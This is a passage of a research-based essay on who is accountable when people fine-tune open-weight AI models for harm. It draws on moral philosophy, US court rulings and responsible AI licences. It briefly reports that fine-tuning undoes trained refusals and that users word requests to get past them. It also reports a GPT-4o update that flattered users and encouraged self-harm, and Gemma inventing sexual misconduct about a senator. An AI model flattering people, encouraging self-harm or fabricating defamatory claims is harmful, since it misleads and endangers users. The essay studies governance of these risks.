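# Does a developer's intended purpose still count once an AI model's weights are public?

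## Open weights, fine-tuning and where a developer states a purpose

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and change. Meta, Google, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba have all released such models, usually with a statement of their purpose and sometimes with a list of forbidden uses. The statement does not technically prevent anyone who has the weights from retraining the model for another use, including one the developer expressly ruled out. If that use injures somebody, the developer can point to its stated purpose, and the injured person can reply that the developer built the model and gave it away.

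The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, says it is unclear who should be accountable when people modify open-weight models for harmful ends. Nine months later, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) still treated this as an open question in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Several of them work at Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models.

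### What weights are

A language or image model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that applies them. The program turns an input, such as a question or a photograph, into numbers, combines these with the weights through many layers of arithmetic, and converts the result into text or an image. The developer sets the weights through training rather than by hand. During training, the developer runs huge numbers of examples through the model, measures how far each output is from the target, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error.

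A model's weights take far more computing to produce than to copy. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger of the two open-weight models has 116.8 billion parameters and took 2.1 million hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips to train. Its file is about 61 gibibytes, and it runs on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller model needs only 16 gigabytes, which a good laptop has.

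Developers who keep their weights private offer the model through a website or an API (application programming interface), which lets other software send it requests. Every request passes through computers that the developer or a partner controls.

Developers of open-weight models seldom publish the training data and the full code, so the common label "open source" is mostly wrong. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) explain in *Beyond the Binary* that the weights still matter most for governance because they are the part that lets other people repurpose a model.

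### What publishing them does

A developer cannot recall model weights once they are public. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and restored the old version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares this case with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights that the company could not have withdrawn in the same way. At the time of the comparison, people were downloading it more than 3 million times a month. A hosting platform such as Hugging Face, the largest public library of models, can delete its copy. Bengio and colleagues think this stops many casual users, but anyone who kept the file can pass it on. The French company Mistral released one of its models over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system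 designed so that no single party controls it.

Some developers therefore release a model in stages. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI first gave its GLM-5.3 model to vetted security partners, then offered wider access and an API, and published the weights last, after its safety evaluations. Until then, Z.AI could still change its plans.

The developer also can no longer see what people do with the model. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a government agency that studied open weights in 2024, treats this as both a benefit and a drawback. A hospital or a bank can run the model on its own machines without sending confidential records to anyone. For the same reason, the developer cannot notice a pattern of abuse, close an account or trace a harmful image back to the person who made it.

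Once a model's weights are public, users can remove its safeguards. Some safeguards sit outside the model, such as a filter that checks each request and output, and a user who runs the model on their own computer can leave the filter out. Others are in the weights, because the developer trained the model to refuse certain requests, and researchers have repeatedly undone such refusals by training the model further. Closed models are vulnerable too, since users find wordings that get past the refusals and some companies sell fine-tuning through an API. But the company can monitor how a closed model is used, fix weaknesses and cut off users.

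### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data. It uses the procedure described above but starts from weights that already work and usually needs far fewer examples, so it costs a tiny fraction as much as the original training. People use it to adapt models to languages the big companies neglect, legal drafting or medical note-taking. Developers encourage this, and OpenAI invites users on a help page to "fine-tune or adapt" the gpt-oss models with whatever tools they like.

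People also use the same fine-tuning procedure for harmful ends, with different training examples. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals when the person doing it means no harm, which complicates any rule that considers only deliberate misuse.

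People can misuse a modified model without knowing how to modify one. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, who run models as they find them, from skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to the original developer's. They worry most about how these groups interact, as when one capable modifier strips a model's safeguards and republishes it, and ordinary users then download and run it. A single injury may thus involve a developer, a modifier, a hosting platform and a user, who may live in four different countries and never have communicated with each other.

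### Where to look for a purpose

A developer's purpose for a model can appear in at least five places.

- The licence is the legal permission to copy, use and change the model. Some developers take over an ordinary software licence such as Apache 2.0, which allows almost any use, while others write use restrictions into the licence itself.
- An acceptable use policy is a separate document on what users may and may not do, and a developer can make agreement to it a condition of the licence.
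- A model card is a descriptive document, something like a product data sheet, in which the developer sets out technical details, intended uses, test results and known limits.
- Marketing covers launch posts, demonstrations and help pages.
- The training itself is evidence of a different kind, since it consists of what the developer did and not of what it wrote. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to refuse requests for illicit advice, among other things, and filtered hazardous biological knowledge out of their training data.

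These sources can conflict, and the gpt-oss release is a fairly mild example. OpenAI released the models under Apache 2.0 and its own *Usage Policy*, in which users of the smaller model agree only "to comply with all applicable law". It trained the models to refuse requests according to a different standard, its own safety policies. In the model card, OpenAI reports that the larger model nearly matches o3, one of its closed models, on a test built from realistic health conversations. It hopes the release will make "health intelligence" more widely accessible, but also says the models are "not intended for the diagnosis or treatment of disease". If a clinic fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to diagnose patients in a country where the law permits this, it would appear to break neither the licence nor the policy, but it would be using the model for a purpose the card disclaims.

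The documents about Stable Diffusion, an image generator from 2022, contradict each other more openly. Stability AI, in *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, told users that the licence allowed commercial and non-commercial use. The stated aim of the licence, Rombach, Esser and contributors' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), is "open and responsible downstream use". But the model card, in the copy on Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-4* page, describes the model as "intended for research purposes only", though it lists making artworks and use in creative tools among the possible research areas. If a critic cited the card to object to a studio selling posters made with the model, the studio could cite the licence in reply.

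Two smaller details further weaken these documents as evidence of what anyone intended. The card's section on misuse was taken from the card of a different image generator, with a note that it applied in the same way. Stability AI also presented its safety filter as a way to remove images that the *user* might not want, with settings that anyone could readily adjust, which makes the filter more a default than a prohibition.

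Google cited the intended purpose of its Gemma models after a US senator complained about an answer from Gemma. Gemma is a family of open-weight models that Google also ran on AI Studio, its website for developers. In a letter to Google, the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn reported that Gemma had answered a question about the senator with an entirely false story of sexual misconduct, with links that led to error pages or unrelated articles. The senator called this defamation. On 31 October 2025, Google removed Gemma from AI Studio. In a statement that VentureBeat quoted, Google said that it "never intended this to be a consumer tool or model" and that AI Studio users had to attest that they were developers.

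Google's earlier words fit this only in part. In its launch post, *Introducing Gemma 3*, Google invited readers to try that generation of the model in their browser through AI Studio, with "no setup needed". In the model card, *gemma-3-27b-it-qat-q4_0-gguf*, Google lists chatbots and virtual assistants under "Intended Usage" and notes that the list is not comprehensive. The best support for Google's position is a caution further down the card that the models "are not knowledge bases" and may produce incorrect facts. Nobody had fine-tuned anything in this case. Google could withdraw the hosted version because it ran on Google's machines, but copies that people had already downloaded were unaffected.

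Anyone who wants to give weight to a developer's purpose must first decide which statement of it to trust. It is sensible to trust one published with the weights more than one made after an injury, because the earlier statement could have guided the people who downloaded the model, and after an injury the developer has a reason to describe its purpose narrowly. A ban on a use also looks more sincere if the developer trained the model to refuse that use.

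### Blame and liability

Even a clear and sincere purpose may count morally but not legally, or the reverse. Moral responsibility includes blame and the duty to repair harm. People blame someone for what she meant to do, or for carelessness about what others might do. The duty to repair can apply even when no one is to blame. A driver who skids on ice that nobody could have expected and knocks down a garden wall has done nothing wrong, but may still owe the owner some help rebuilding it.

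Legal weight varies with the branch of law:

- Contract law enforces terms that somebody accepted, so the wording of a licence matters most there.
- The law of compensation, which English-speaking lawyers call tort, settles who must pay an injured person. In some cases a manufacturer has to pay for a defective product even though nobody proves that it was careless.
- Regulation imposes duties in advance, such as testing or documentation, and an authority may be able to fine a company that neglects them before anyone gets hurt.
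- Criminal law provides for punishment, and for most serious offences a prosecutor must prove a guilty state of mind.

A sentence in a licence can decide a contract case but may give a developer little protection against a claim by someone who never agreed to the licence. A company can also owe compensation without deserving blame, or the reverse.

Accountability for a modified model could rest on any of five anchors, and the developer's purpose matters to a different degree under each:

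- Intent: the developer answers for harmful uses that it aimed at or encouraged.
- Licence terms: a developer that forbids a use in writing, and obliges everyone down the chain to keep the ban, can hold whoever breaks it to account.
- Foreseeability: the developer answers for misuse that a reasonable maker would have expected, even if it forbade that misuse.
- The modifier's choice: whoever retrains the model for a new use takes over responsibility for the result.
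- Capability: duties follow from what the model can do, including after modification, whatever anyone meant it for.

### An invented case

A company uses 10^24 FLOP to train a model that handles images and text. (A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the total is the usual measure of how much computing a training run took.) The company publishes the weights under a licence that allows creative and research use and forbids sexual images of real people.

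A hobbyist downloads the weights and fine-tunes the model to make such images. This takes 10^19 FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the compute used in the original training. The hobbyist then republishes the modified model without the restriction.

A third person, who has never seen the company's licence, downloads the hobbyist's version and uses it to make sexual images of a neighbour. The neighbour suffers a psychological injury, which a doctor diagnoses.

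## First view: developers answer for what they intend

On the first view, the company in the invented case is responsible for the neighbour's injury only if it intended or encouraged such harm. The company wanted artists and researchers to use its model. The hobbyist and the third person wanted sexual images of real people and made some effort to get them, so those two should bear the blame and liability.

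### Intending harm and foreseeing it

Moral philosophers have long distinguished harm that a person intends from harm that a person merely expects. Under the best-known version of this distinction, the doctrine of double effect, it can be permissible to cause harm as a side effect of doing good, even where it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* credits the idea to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that someone may kill an attacker in self-defence if they aim to save their own life and use no more force than they need.

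The usual modern illustration compares two bomber pilots. One bombs a military target, knowing that civilians nearby will die. The other bombs civilians to break the enemy's will to fight. Even if both raids kill the same number of civilians, and those deaths are equally certain beforehand, many people think the first raid can be permissible and the second cannot. The first pilot's plan would still have worked if all the civilians had survived, but the second pilot's would have failed.

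A traditional formulation, by Joseph Mangan in 1949, has four conditions:

- The act is good in itself, or at least neutral.
- The person intends the good effect and not the bad one.
- The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
- The person has a proportionately serious reason for allowing the bad effect.

Many philosophers add that the person must try to keep the harm small and look for less harmful alternatives. Michael Walzer argued that this can mean accepting extra risk or giving up some of the benefit.

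The company in the invented case does well on the first three conditions. Publishing a model is not wrong in itself, and sexual images of the neighbour did nothing to help artists or researchers. The other requirements are harder to meet. The company has to show that the release did enough good to outweigh the harm it expected, and that it could not have achieved much the same benefit at less risk, for example by removing sexual images from the training data. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people commonly misread double effect as meaning that harm is permissible, or that nobody is responsible for it, just because nobody intended it. A doctor who intends only to relieve the pain of kidney stones is still not justified in giving a lethal dose of morphine.

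So the doctrine supports the claim that expected harm needs a weaker justification than intended harm, but a developer still has to justify the harm it expects.

### Another person's choice

The company can also point out that other people chose to do the harm. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré described a relevant principle in English and American law. A person normally bears no criminal responsibility for a harm if someone else, who is not working with them, steps in freely, deliberately and with full information, and either means to cause the harm or recklessly risks it. In the invented case, two such people stand between the company and the neighbour.

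The philosopher Alan Gewirth defended a moral principle along these lines. In an example from the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Philosopher's Corner*, terrorists threaten to destroy a city with a nuclear bomb unless a man tortures his mother. Gewirth held that the son must refuse, and that the terrorists alone would then be responsible for the explosion. It is a strong example, but unlike the son, a developer has supplied something that the wrongdoer used.

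It is also hard to explain why a second person's choice should matter so much. In *Accountability and Intervening Agency*, Bazargan-Forward (2016) cites the legal scholar Sanford Kadish, who found the idea's origin "a bit mysterious", and the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who called it "an intuition in search of a foundation". Probability may be part of the explanation. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a friend who borrows your car will race it illegally, and a 10% chance that the race will injure a pedestrian. By lending the car you create a 5% risk of injury, while your friend creates a 10% risk by racing it.

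This discount mostly disappears when a model's weights are public. If a million people download them and one in 10,000 would use the model to abuse someone, the developer should expect about a hundred abusers. Even without knowing who they will be, it can hardly treat the abuse as unlikely.

Bazargan-Forward argues that the later actor does behave worse, though for a different reason, and that the earlier one stays accountable. In one example, a construction worker carelessly leaves the keys in a bulldozer overnight, and a vandal drives it and damages property. The vandal wrongs the property's owners, and also wrongs the worker by turning the worker's carelessness into a contribution to something the worker never wanted. But if the vandal escapes, the owners may still demand compensation from the worker.

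In the invented case, this gives the company's stated purpose a limited role. The company had forbidden sexual images of real people, so it can object that the hobbyist used its work for a purpose it had rejected. That seems a good reason for the hobbyist to bear more of the cost. But it does not help the neighbour, who may be unable to find either the hobbyist or the third person.

The bulldozer argument has two gaps when applied to AI models. Bazargan-Forward starts with someone who has already acted wrongly by creating a risk, so the argument cannot show that publishing the weights was wrong. It also covers only harm that would not have happened without the first person's act. If the hobbyist could have fine-tuned a rival's model just as easily, the company could say that its release made no difference. But every developer of a similar model could say the same, and the neighbour would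 then have no claim against any of them.

### Does intention decide what a person may do?

Many philosophers now doubt that intention has the role that double effect gives it. In his half of *Intention and Permissibility*, written with Dancy, Scanlon imagines a military commander who describes a planned raid on a munitions factory to the prime minister and asks whether it would be morally permissible. The raid will kill some civilians, and their deaths will probably weaken public support for the war. Scanlon argues that it would be absurd for the prime minister to reply that it depends on the commander's intention, and that the prime minister should instead ask about the factory, the number of deaths and the alternatives.

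Judith Jarvis Thomson, whose work Scanlon builds on, gives the example of a doctor who dislikes a dying patient. The patient is in great pain and wants a drug that will relieve the pain but is fatal. The doctor gives the drug and enjoys the thought of being rid of the patient. This is a serious moral fault in the doctor, but it does not follow that the patient should have had to wait for a kinder one.

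Scanlon's explanation is that people use moral principles both to decide what to do and, afterwards, to judge how somebody decided. Intentions matter when judging a person because they show what that person counted as a reason, but they usually do not add to the reasons for or against the act itself. Scanlon develops this into an account of blame in *Moral Dimensions* (2008).

Suppose two companies publish identical image models on the same day, with the same licence. One founder hopes that people will make art, while the other says nothing in public but hopes that users will humiliate women. Both releases carry the same risk, and any good reason to forbid one is a reason to forbid the other, but the second founder deserves much harsher blame.

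In practice, people may misjudge what a developer intended. Joshua Knobe's experiments, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, suggest that people are more likely to call an outcome intentional when they disapprove of it. A jury that has just seen the harm might therefore conclude too readily that the company intended it. The same bias could distort philosophers' examples. Moschella reports an objection by Steinhoff, who finds that when two cases differ only in the agent's intention, they no longer seem morally different.

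McMahan (2009), in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, thinks such criticisms have probably made double effect a minority view among moral philosophers, but defends it. McMahan argues that nobody needs to decide what to do by inspecting their own intentions. A pilot who already plans to kill children to terrorise the enemy can ask whether it is permissible to bomb for that reason, and the answer is no.

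McMahan also replies to the complaint that an intention is only a fact about the agent and makes no difference to the victim. In one example, an enemy is about to murder an innocent man. A bystander could shoot the enemy to prevent the murder, but has no duty to do so because the gun's recoil would break several of the bystander's bones. Most people would say that the bystander still may not shoot the innocent man to keep his organs fit for transplant, even though he is about to die anyway. The man dies at the same time whether the enemy or the bystander kills him, so only the killer differs. Many critics of double effect believe that killing is worse than letting die, which means they accept that some facts about the agent matter. McMahan argues that they therefore cannot reject intention merely because it is another such fact.

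The reply works against those critics, though not against someone who thinks only consequences count. But it does little to help developers. McMahan observes that most people have thought a bad intention can make an otherwise permissible act wrong, but few have thought a good intention can make a wrong act permissible. So even if intention matters, a harmful purpose can count against a release more readily than a harmless purpose can excuse one.

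### Knowingly supplying a wrongdoer

People can share responsibility for a wrong without wanting it for its own sake. Someone who lends a car to a friend, knowing that the friend will race it through a town, has some responsibility if the friend hits a pedestrian. A defender of the first view can accept this and still distinguish the lender from a shopkeeper who sells kitchen knives, because the lender knew which person would misuse the car and how, while the shopkeeper knows only that a customer may someday stab someone.

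US law on aiding and abetting, which means helping somebody else commit a wrong, makes roughly this distinction. In *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously that a helper must take part in a crime and want it to happen. Knowing that some buyers will misuse the goods does not make an ordinary merchant liable for every misuse.

The Court contrasted two of its earlier cases. In *Direct Sales* (1943), it had upheld the conviction of a mail-order pharmacy that supplied morphine to a small-town doctor, who distributed it illegally. An average physician needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. The pharmacy sold this doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, at least 300 times as much morphine. It offered discounts on the biggest orders and used high-pressure sales methods, even though the authorities had warned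 it that lawbreaking doctors were buying from it.

The other case was *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). After an Islamic State gunman killed a man in an Istanbul nightclub, the man's family sued Twitter, Google and Facebook. They argued that the companies knew the group was using their services to recruit and raise money, and did too little to remove it. The Court ruled that this was not aiding and abetting, because the companies had treated the group like any of their billion-plus other users and had at most "stood back and watched".

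In *Smith & Wesson*, the Mexican government sued seven American gun makers over weapons that reached drug cartels. By its account, up to 90% of the guns that police recovered at crime scenes in Mexico came from the United States. The makers sold to distributors, who sold to dealers, and a small minority of dealers sold to traffickers. Mexico argued that the makers knew about these dealers and kept supplying them, failed to control distribution, and designed some guns, such as a pistol called "El Jefe", to attract cartel members.

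The U.S. Supreme Court had little doubt that some dealers sold guns illegally and that the gun makers knew it. But Mexico had not named those dealers or shown that the makers gave them special treatment. The makers' failure to impose controls was an omission, which rarely counts as aiding a crime. Guns with Spanish names could also appeal to millions of law-abiding customers.

A developer that publishes weights is in a similar position to the gun makers, since it offers the same file to everybody. Its position is better in one respect, because it usually knows even less about who will use the file. Its position would be closer to the pharmacy's if it gave special help to a group it knew was making abusive images, for instance by adjusting the training code for them.

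### Copyright law and the two routes to intent

The U.S. Supreme Court also put intention ahead of knowledge in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, decided on 25 March 2026. The case was about contributory liability, one way a company can be liable for copyright infringement by its users. The Court ruled that a company is liable in this way only if it intended people to use its service to infringe. A copyright owner can prove this intent by showing that the company induced infringement or supplied a service tailored to it. The Court took both kinds of proof from earlier decisions about video recorders and file-sharing software.

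In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), copyright owners sued Sony over the Betamax, a machine that recorded television programmes on tape. People could use it to copy programmes illegally and sell them, or to record a programme and watch it later at home, which the Court considered lawful. Because the machine was "capable of substantial noninfringing uses", selling it did not make Sony liable for what customers copied.

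*Grokster* (2005) was about two companies that distributed file-sharing software. The software had lawful uses, but the companies promoted it as a tool for infringement and advertised it to people who had used earlier infringing services. Their revenue grew with use, and they had not tried to filter out infringing files. The Court held that a jury could find them liable for inducement. It added that failing to prevent infringement would not have been enough without other evidence of intent.

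Cox, an internet provider with about six million subscribers, had not promoted infringement. Sony and other music companies hired a firm to trace illegal copying, and over about two years it sent Cox 163,148 notices identifying the connections involved. Cox's contract forbade infringement, and the company said it warned and suspended subscribers, who could lose all service after 13 notices. It cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement in that period, but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Sony pointed to statements by Cox employees suggesting they would rather protect revenue than act on the notices.

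A jury found Cox liable for wilful infringement of 10,017 works and awarded $1 billion. An appeals court upheld the finding that Cox had contributed to infringement, since it kept serving people it knew were infringing, but ordered a new decision on damages. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the finding of contributory infringement because Cox had not encouraged anybody to infringe and an internet connection has many lawful uses. The Court held that knowing about infringement and doing too little to stop it did not amount to intending it.

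According to Ochoa (2026) in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, the decision appears to reject an older test under which a company could be liable if it knew of infringement and materially contributed to it.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority's rule was too narrow. She thought *Grokster* had left room for other forms of fault, including aiding and abetting. Courts can sometimes infer intent from knowledge. Someone who hands over a gun knowing that the recipient will shoot somebody with it may count as intentionally helping with the shooting, even without wanting it to happen. Cox's knowledge was less specific, because a notice identified only a connection, which anyone in the household or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password might have been using.

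Sotomayor also objected to the incentives the majority had created. In 1998 Congress offered internet providers protection from some copyright claims if they adopted a policy of cutting off repeat infringers. Under the new rule, a provider would have little reason to seek that protection. It could even sell a connection to a customer who said another provider had cut them off for years of piracy.

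For open-weight developers, the two opinions would probably lead to the same result in most cases. A general image model has many lawful uses, so the developer has not tailored it to abuse. The developer also rarely knows which downloader will cause harm, and Sotomayor's approach depends on such knowledge. A ban in the licence would help the developer show that it had discouraged misuse, but would not decide the case. The majority cited warnings, suspensions and terminations to show how Cox had discouraged infringement, and an open-weight developer can do none of these things to someone who already has the file.

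None of these decisions settles a product-defect claim. *Sony*, *Grokster* and *Cox* were about copyright, and *Taamneh* was about a terrorism statute. *Smith & Wesson* was decided under a law that shields the gun industry from most lawsuits over criminal misuse. In all five, the Court considered when one party answers for somebody else's wrong. If the neighbour argued that the company had designed its model badly or carelessly, the claim would be about the company's own conduct.

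### Offences defined by a tool's purpose

Lawmakers have also made it illegal to create or supply certain tools, even if nobody uses them. They usually define these tools by purpose, so intention still matters, but it is easier to prove because a prosecutor can look at how somebody built and advertised the tool.

The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 bans anyone from supplying a tool "primarily designed or produced" to get round the digital locks on copyrighted works. It also bans tools that have only limited commercially significant uses besides breaking those locks, and tools that the supplier markets for that purpose. These tests resemble the ways of showing intent in *Cox*.

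The Budapest Convention, a 2001 cybercrime treaty, has a similar rule for hacking tools. Article 6 requires countries to criminalise making or distributing programs "designed or adapted primarily" for offences such as breaking into computers, if the person intends somebody to use them that way. It exempts tools for authorised security testing, and countries can opt out of much of the article.

The UK government put an offence aimed at AI image generators into its Crime and Policing Bill of 2025. The offence covers making, adapting, possessing or supplying anything "made or adapted" for creating child sexual abuse images. The definition covers information in electronic form, which appears to include a file of weights.

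These definitions fit a purpose-built fine-tune much better than the original model. Somebody who trains an image model on abuse material has adapted it for making more of it, and the training examples are good evidence of that. The word "adapted" covers this person even if the model they started with was lawful. The original developer trained the model on a vast range of images for many different uses.

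A modifier who only removes a model's refusals is harder to prosecute. The modified model will help with crimes, but it will also write poems and summarise contracts, so a prosecutor may struggle to show that its main purpose is criminal.

In March 2026 the European Parliament backed an addition to the EU's AI Act that would ban "nudification" systems, which make sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Parliament's version exempted systems with effective safety measures against such images. The exemption focuses on what a provider did to prevent abuse rather than on what the system is for. Open-weight developers might struggle to qualify, since a safeguard that users can train away may not count as effective.

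In the invented case, the hobbyist fine-tuned the model only for sexual images, so the modified version is an obvious target for a nudification ban, much more so than the company's general-purpose original. The UK offence would not apply if the neighbour is an adult, and the hacking and copyright rules are irrelevant.

### A harmless purpose and a harmful expectation

On the facts so far, the company is not responsible under the first view, because it forbade the images, did not promote them and knew nothing about the hobbyist. The case is harder when a company writes the same licence but expects people to ignore it.

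Suppose the company's staff notice, before publishing the next version, that a large share of downloads comes from forums where people trade sexual images of celebrities. They say nothing, because the downloads impress investors, and publish the new version with the same ban. The third person then uses that version to harm the neighbour. The company would still not be liable for the user's wrong under the reasoning in *Cox*. It knew what some people would do and profited from it, but much the same was true of Cox. Sotomayor's approach would probably not help the neighbour either, because the company did not know which users would cause harm.

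The result would change if the company advertised on those forums or published a guide to making the images. A court could then disregard the licence and treat the company like the file-sharing firms in *Grokster*. In a 1911 case that the U.S. Supreme Court cited in *Cox*, a film producer was liable because it "not only expected but invoked by advertisement" the infringing use of its films. Under this test, a developer that expects abuse is safer if it says nothing about it.

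Defenders of the first view can reply that a wider rule would cover too much. As Bloomberg Government's *High Court Should've Done More Than Pick Winner in Copyright Case* (2026) points out, electric companies also make infringement possible, and few people would want them to answer for what customers do with the power. But an electric company cannot supply power that runs a computer yet cuts out when its owner copies a song. The company in the invented case chose its training data and could have left out the sexual images. If it expected the abuse and could have made it much harder at a reasonable cost, the neighbour has a serious complaint whatever the company intended.

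## Second view: a licence can bind others to the developer's purpose

On the first view, the company's ban on sexual images of real people mattered mainly as evidence of what the company wanted. Supporters of responsible AI licences want such a ban to bind other people. If everyone who downloads the model must accept the company's limits, the hobbyist who ignores them breaks an obligation, and the company can sue.

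### The case for use restrictions

A developer often cannot tell from a model's design how it will be used. Contractor, McDuff and colleagues (2020), in *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI*, point out that very similar image models can recognise faces, detect cancer in mammograms or classify buildings from a drone, depending on the training images. A developer who welcomed some of these uses and feared others could publish the model without limits or hold it back, as OpenAI at first did with the full version of its language model GPT-2. Contractor and colleagues propose publishing the model under a licence that forbids specified uses. Companies and governments had already written many ethical guidelines for AI, but nobody could enforce them, whereas courts were familiar with software licences.

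Part of the argument is that developers know their own models' weaknesses. One of Contractor and colleagues' examples is a weather model trained on data from the northeastern United States, which forecasts very poorly elsewhere. Its developer can forbid its use outside that region, but no legislature is likely to pass a law about a single weather model. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a translation system that makes many errors. It may be good enough for recreation but dangerous for medical or legal documents.

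Legislation and lawsuits are also slow. The US Federal Trade Commission sued Facebook in December 2020 partly over its purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. McDuff and colleagues accept that governments are best placed to deal with a technology in the long term. In the meantime, developers release more advanced models every month, and a licence can apply from the day of release.

Finally, a licence can continue to apply as the model passes from one user to the next. Some open-source licences, called copyleft licences, oblige anyone who passes on a modified program to do so on the same terms. Responsible AI licences use this method to pass on a list of forbidden uses.

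These arguments suit some restrictions better than others. A hospital's lawyers may well notice a term that forbids using an image-captioning model to guide blind people, and Contractor and colleagues expect many organisations to police themselves in this way to avoid lawsuits. But somebody who wants to make abusive images probably already knows that the developer disapproves. The developer needs to detect that person's breach and be able to win in court.

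### One licence, clause by clause

The RAIL initiative, which has promoted responsible AI licences since 2019, uses the name RAIL for licences that restrict how people may use a model and require anyone who passes it on to keep at least the same restrictions. If the licence's name includes "Open", the model is also free of charge, and people may share their own versions on other terms as long as they keep the restrictions.

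BigCode OpenRAIL-M is a typical example. According to the OECD's *BigCode OpenRAIL-M License Agreement*, it was the latest licence of this kind in May 2023. It came out of BigCode, a research collaboration that Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow organised to develop StarCoder, a model that writes code. BigCode wrote the licence for use with any machine-learning model.

The licence grants everyone the right to copy, modify and distribute the model, free of charge and with no time limit, and to sell their own versions. But compliance with the list of forbidden uses is "a condition to the grants", so a person who uses the model in a forbidden way arguably no longer has permission. The document is expressly a contract as well as a copyright and patent licence, which gives the developer two possible claims against a violator, one for infringement and one for breach of contract.

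The list's fourteen entries include bans on breaking any applicable law, exploiting minors, making malware, impersonating people to deceive others, and publishing the model's output without a notice that a machine generated it. Some entries depend on the user's intent. The licence forbids spreading verifiably false information only if the user does so "with the purpose of Harming others", and it forbids harassment only if it is intentional. No entry mentions sexual images of real people. Somebody who made such images and kept them private could argue that this was not harassment, so a developer that wants to prevent this should explicitly forbid making them.

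The list also changed between licences. The predecessor to this licence, BigScience (2022), banned medical advice altogether. BigCode bans it only if the user intends it as a substitute for professional advice, so a doctor could use the model as an aid.

Anyone who shares the model, or a modified version of it, may choose a different licence but must include the restrictions or similar ones that serve the same purpose. They must also provide a copy of the original licence, keep its documentation and describe their changes. Letting people use the model through a website counts as sharing. Modified versions include any model built by transferring patterns from the original's weights or outputs, so the restrictions also cover a new model trained to imitate the original.

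A user's rights under the licence end if they sue somebody for patent infringement over the model, but no clause expressly ends them for misuse. The developer reserves the right to restrict forbidden uses remotely, but cannot do so once the file is on somebody else's computer. BigScience's licence is weaker still on termination, because it describes the copyright permission as "irrevocable". Contractor and colleagues' own sample licence is much stricter. After a violation, the developer may end the agreement, demand that the user return or destroy all copies, and publicise the breach on its website for a year.

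### Llama, Apache 2.0 and the open-source objection

Meta's Llama licences combine rules against harmful uses with rules that protect Meta's business. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, quote the main terms for Llama 2, which forbade violence, harassment and the unlicensed practice of professions such as medicine, among other things. The terms also forbade using the model or its output to improve any other large language model, except versions of Llama 2. McDuff and colleagues add that Meta set extra licensing requirements for products with more than 700 million monthly users.

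Meta later dropped the ban on improving other models, but with Llama 3.1 it required developers of derived models to start the models' names with "Llama". In September 2024, with Llama 3.2, it forbade users to circumvent or remove safety measures. This rule covers even someone who only removes a model's refusals, however the modified model is used. It also covers researchers who remove the refusals to study the model's safety, and Henderson and Lemley object that Meta made no exception for them.

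Apache 2.0 and the MIT licence, two common open-source licences, do not restrict how people use a work. People may modify and redistribute it without publishing their own source code, but they must keep the copyright notice.

Many open-source supporters think it should stay that way. The Open Source Definition, the usual standard for such licences, does not allow discrimination against persons, groups or "fields of endeavor". By that standard, a licence that forbids automated policing is not open source, even if the ban is a good idea. (The label also has legal consequences under the EU's AI Act, which exempts some open-source models from certain duties.)

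The objection is partly practical. Modern software combines many components, and if each had its own list of forbidden uses, someone would have to read them all. McDuff and colleagues expect that a system built from parts with different responsible AI licences would usually have to follow the stricter restrictions. Some licences cannot be combined at all. Version 3 of the GPL, a copyleft licence, forbids added restrictions, so nobody can put GPL code under a responsible AI licence.

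Vague terms cause another problem. The licence for JSON, a common data format, states that the software "shall be used for Good, not Evil". Contractor and colleagues observe that most users can probably convince themselves they comply.

McDuff and colleagues want to reduce the confusion without giving up the restrictions. They sorted 77 clauses from seven responsible AI licences into 22 kinds. Almost all the licences restricted discrimination, disinformation and lawbreaking, but they differed over health care and military use. They propose a standard core to which developers can add restrictions for a particular field. This would make the licences easier to read, but they would still not meet the Open Source Definition.

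### Does copyright protect weights?

A copyright licence is an owner's permission to do something that would otherwise be unlawful. If copyright protects the weights, the developer can let people copy them on condition that they avoid certain uses. If copyright does not protect them, people who obtain the file can copy it without the developer's permission, so a copyright licence cannot impose conditions on that copying.

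Henderson, a computer scientist, and Lemley, a law professor, think US copyright law probably does not protect weights, because copyright requires a human author. The US Copyright Office said in its March 2023 guidance on AI-generated works that a person must have creative control over the work, and it compared prompts to "instructions to a commissioned artist". Henderson and Lemley apply this reasoning to training, where developers choose the data and the method but an automated procedure sets the billions of individual numbers in the weights.

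They also point out that copyright does not cover a "procedure, process, system, [or] method of operation", however it is written down. Weights determine how a computer turns an input into an output, so a court could well regard them as a method of operation.

A developer has several possible replies:

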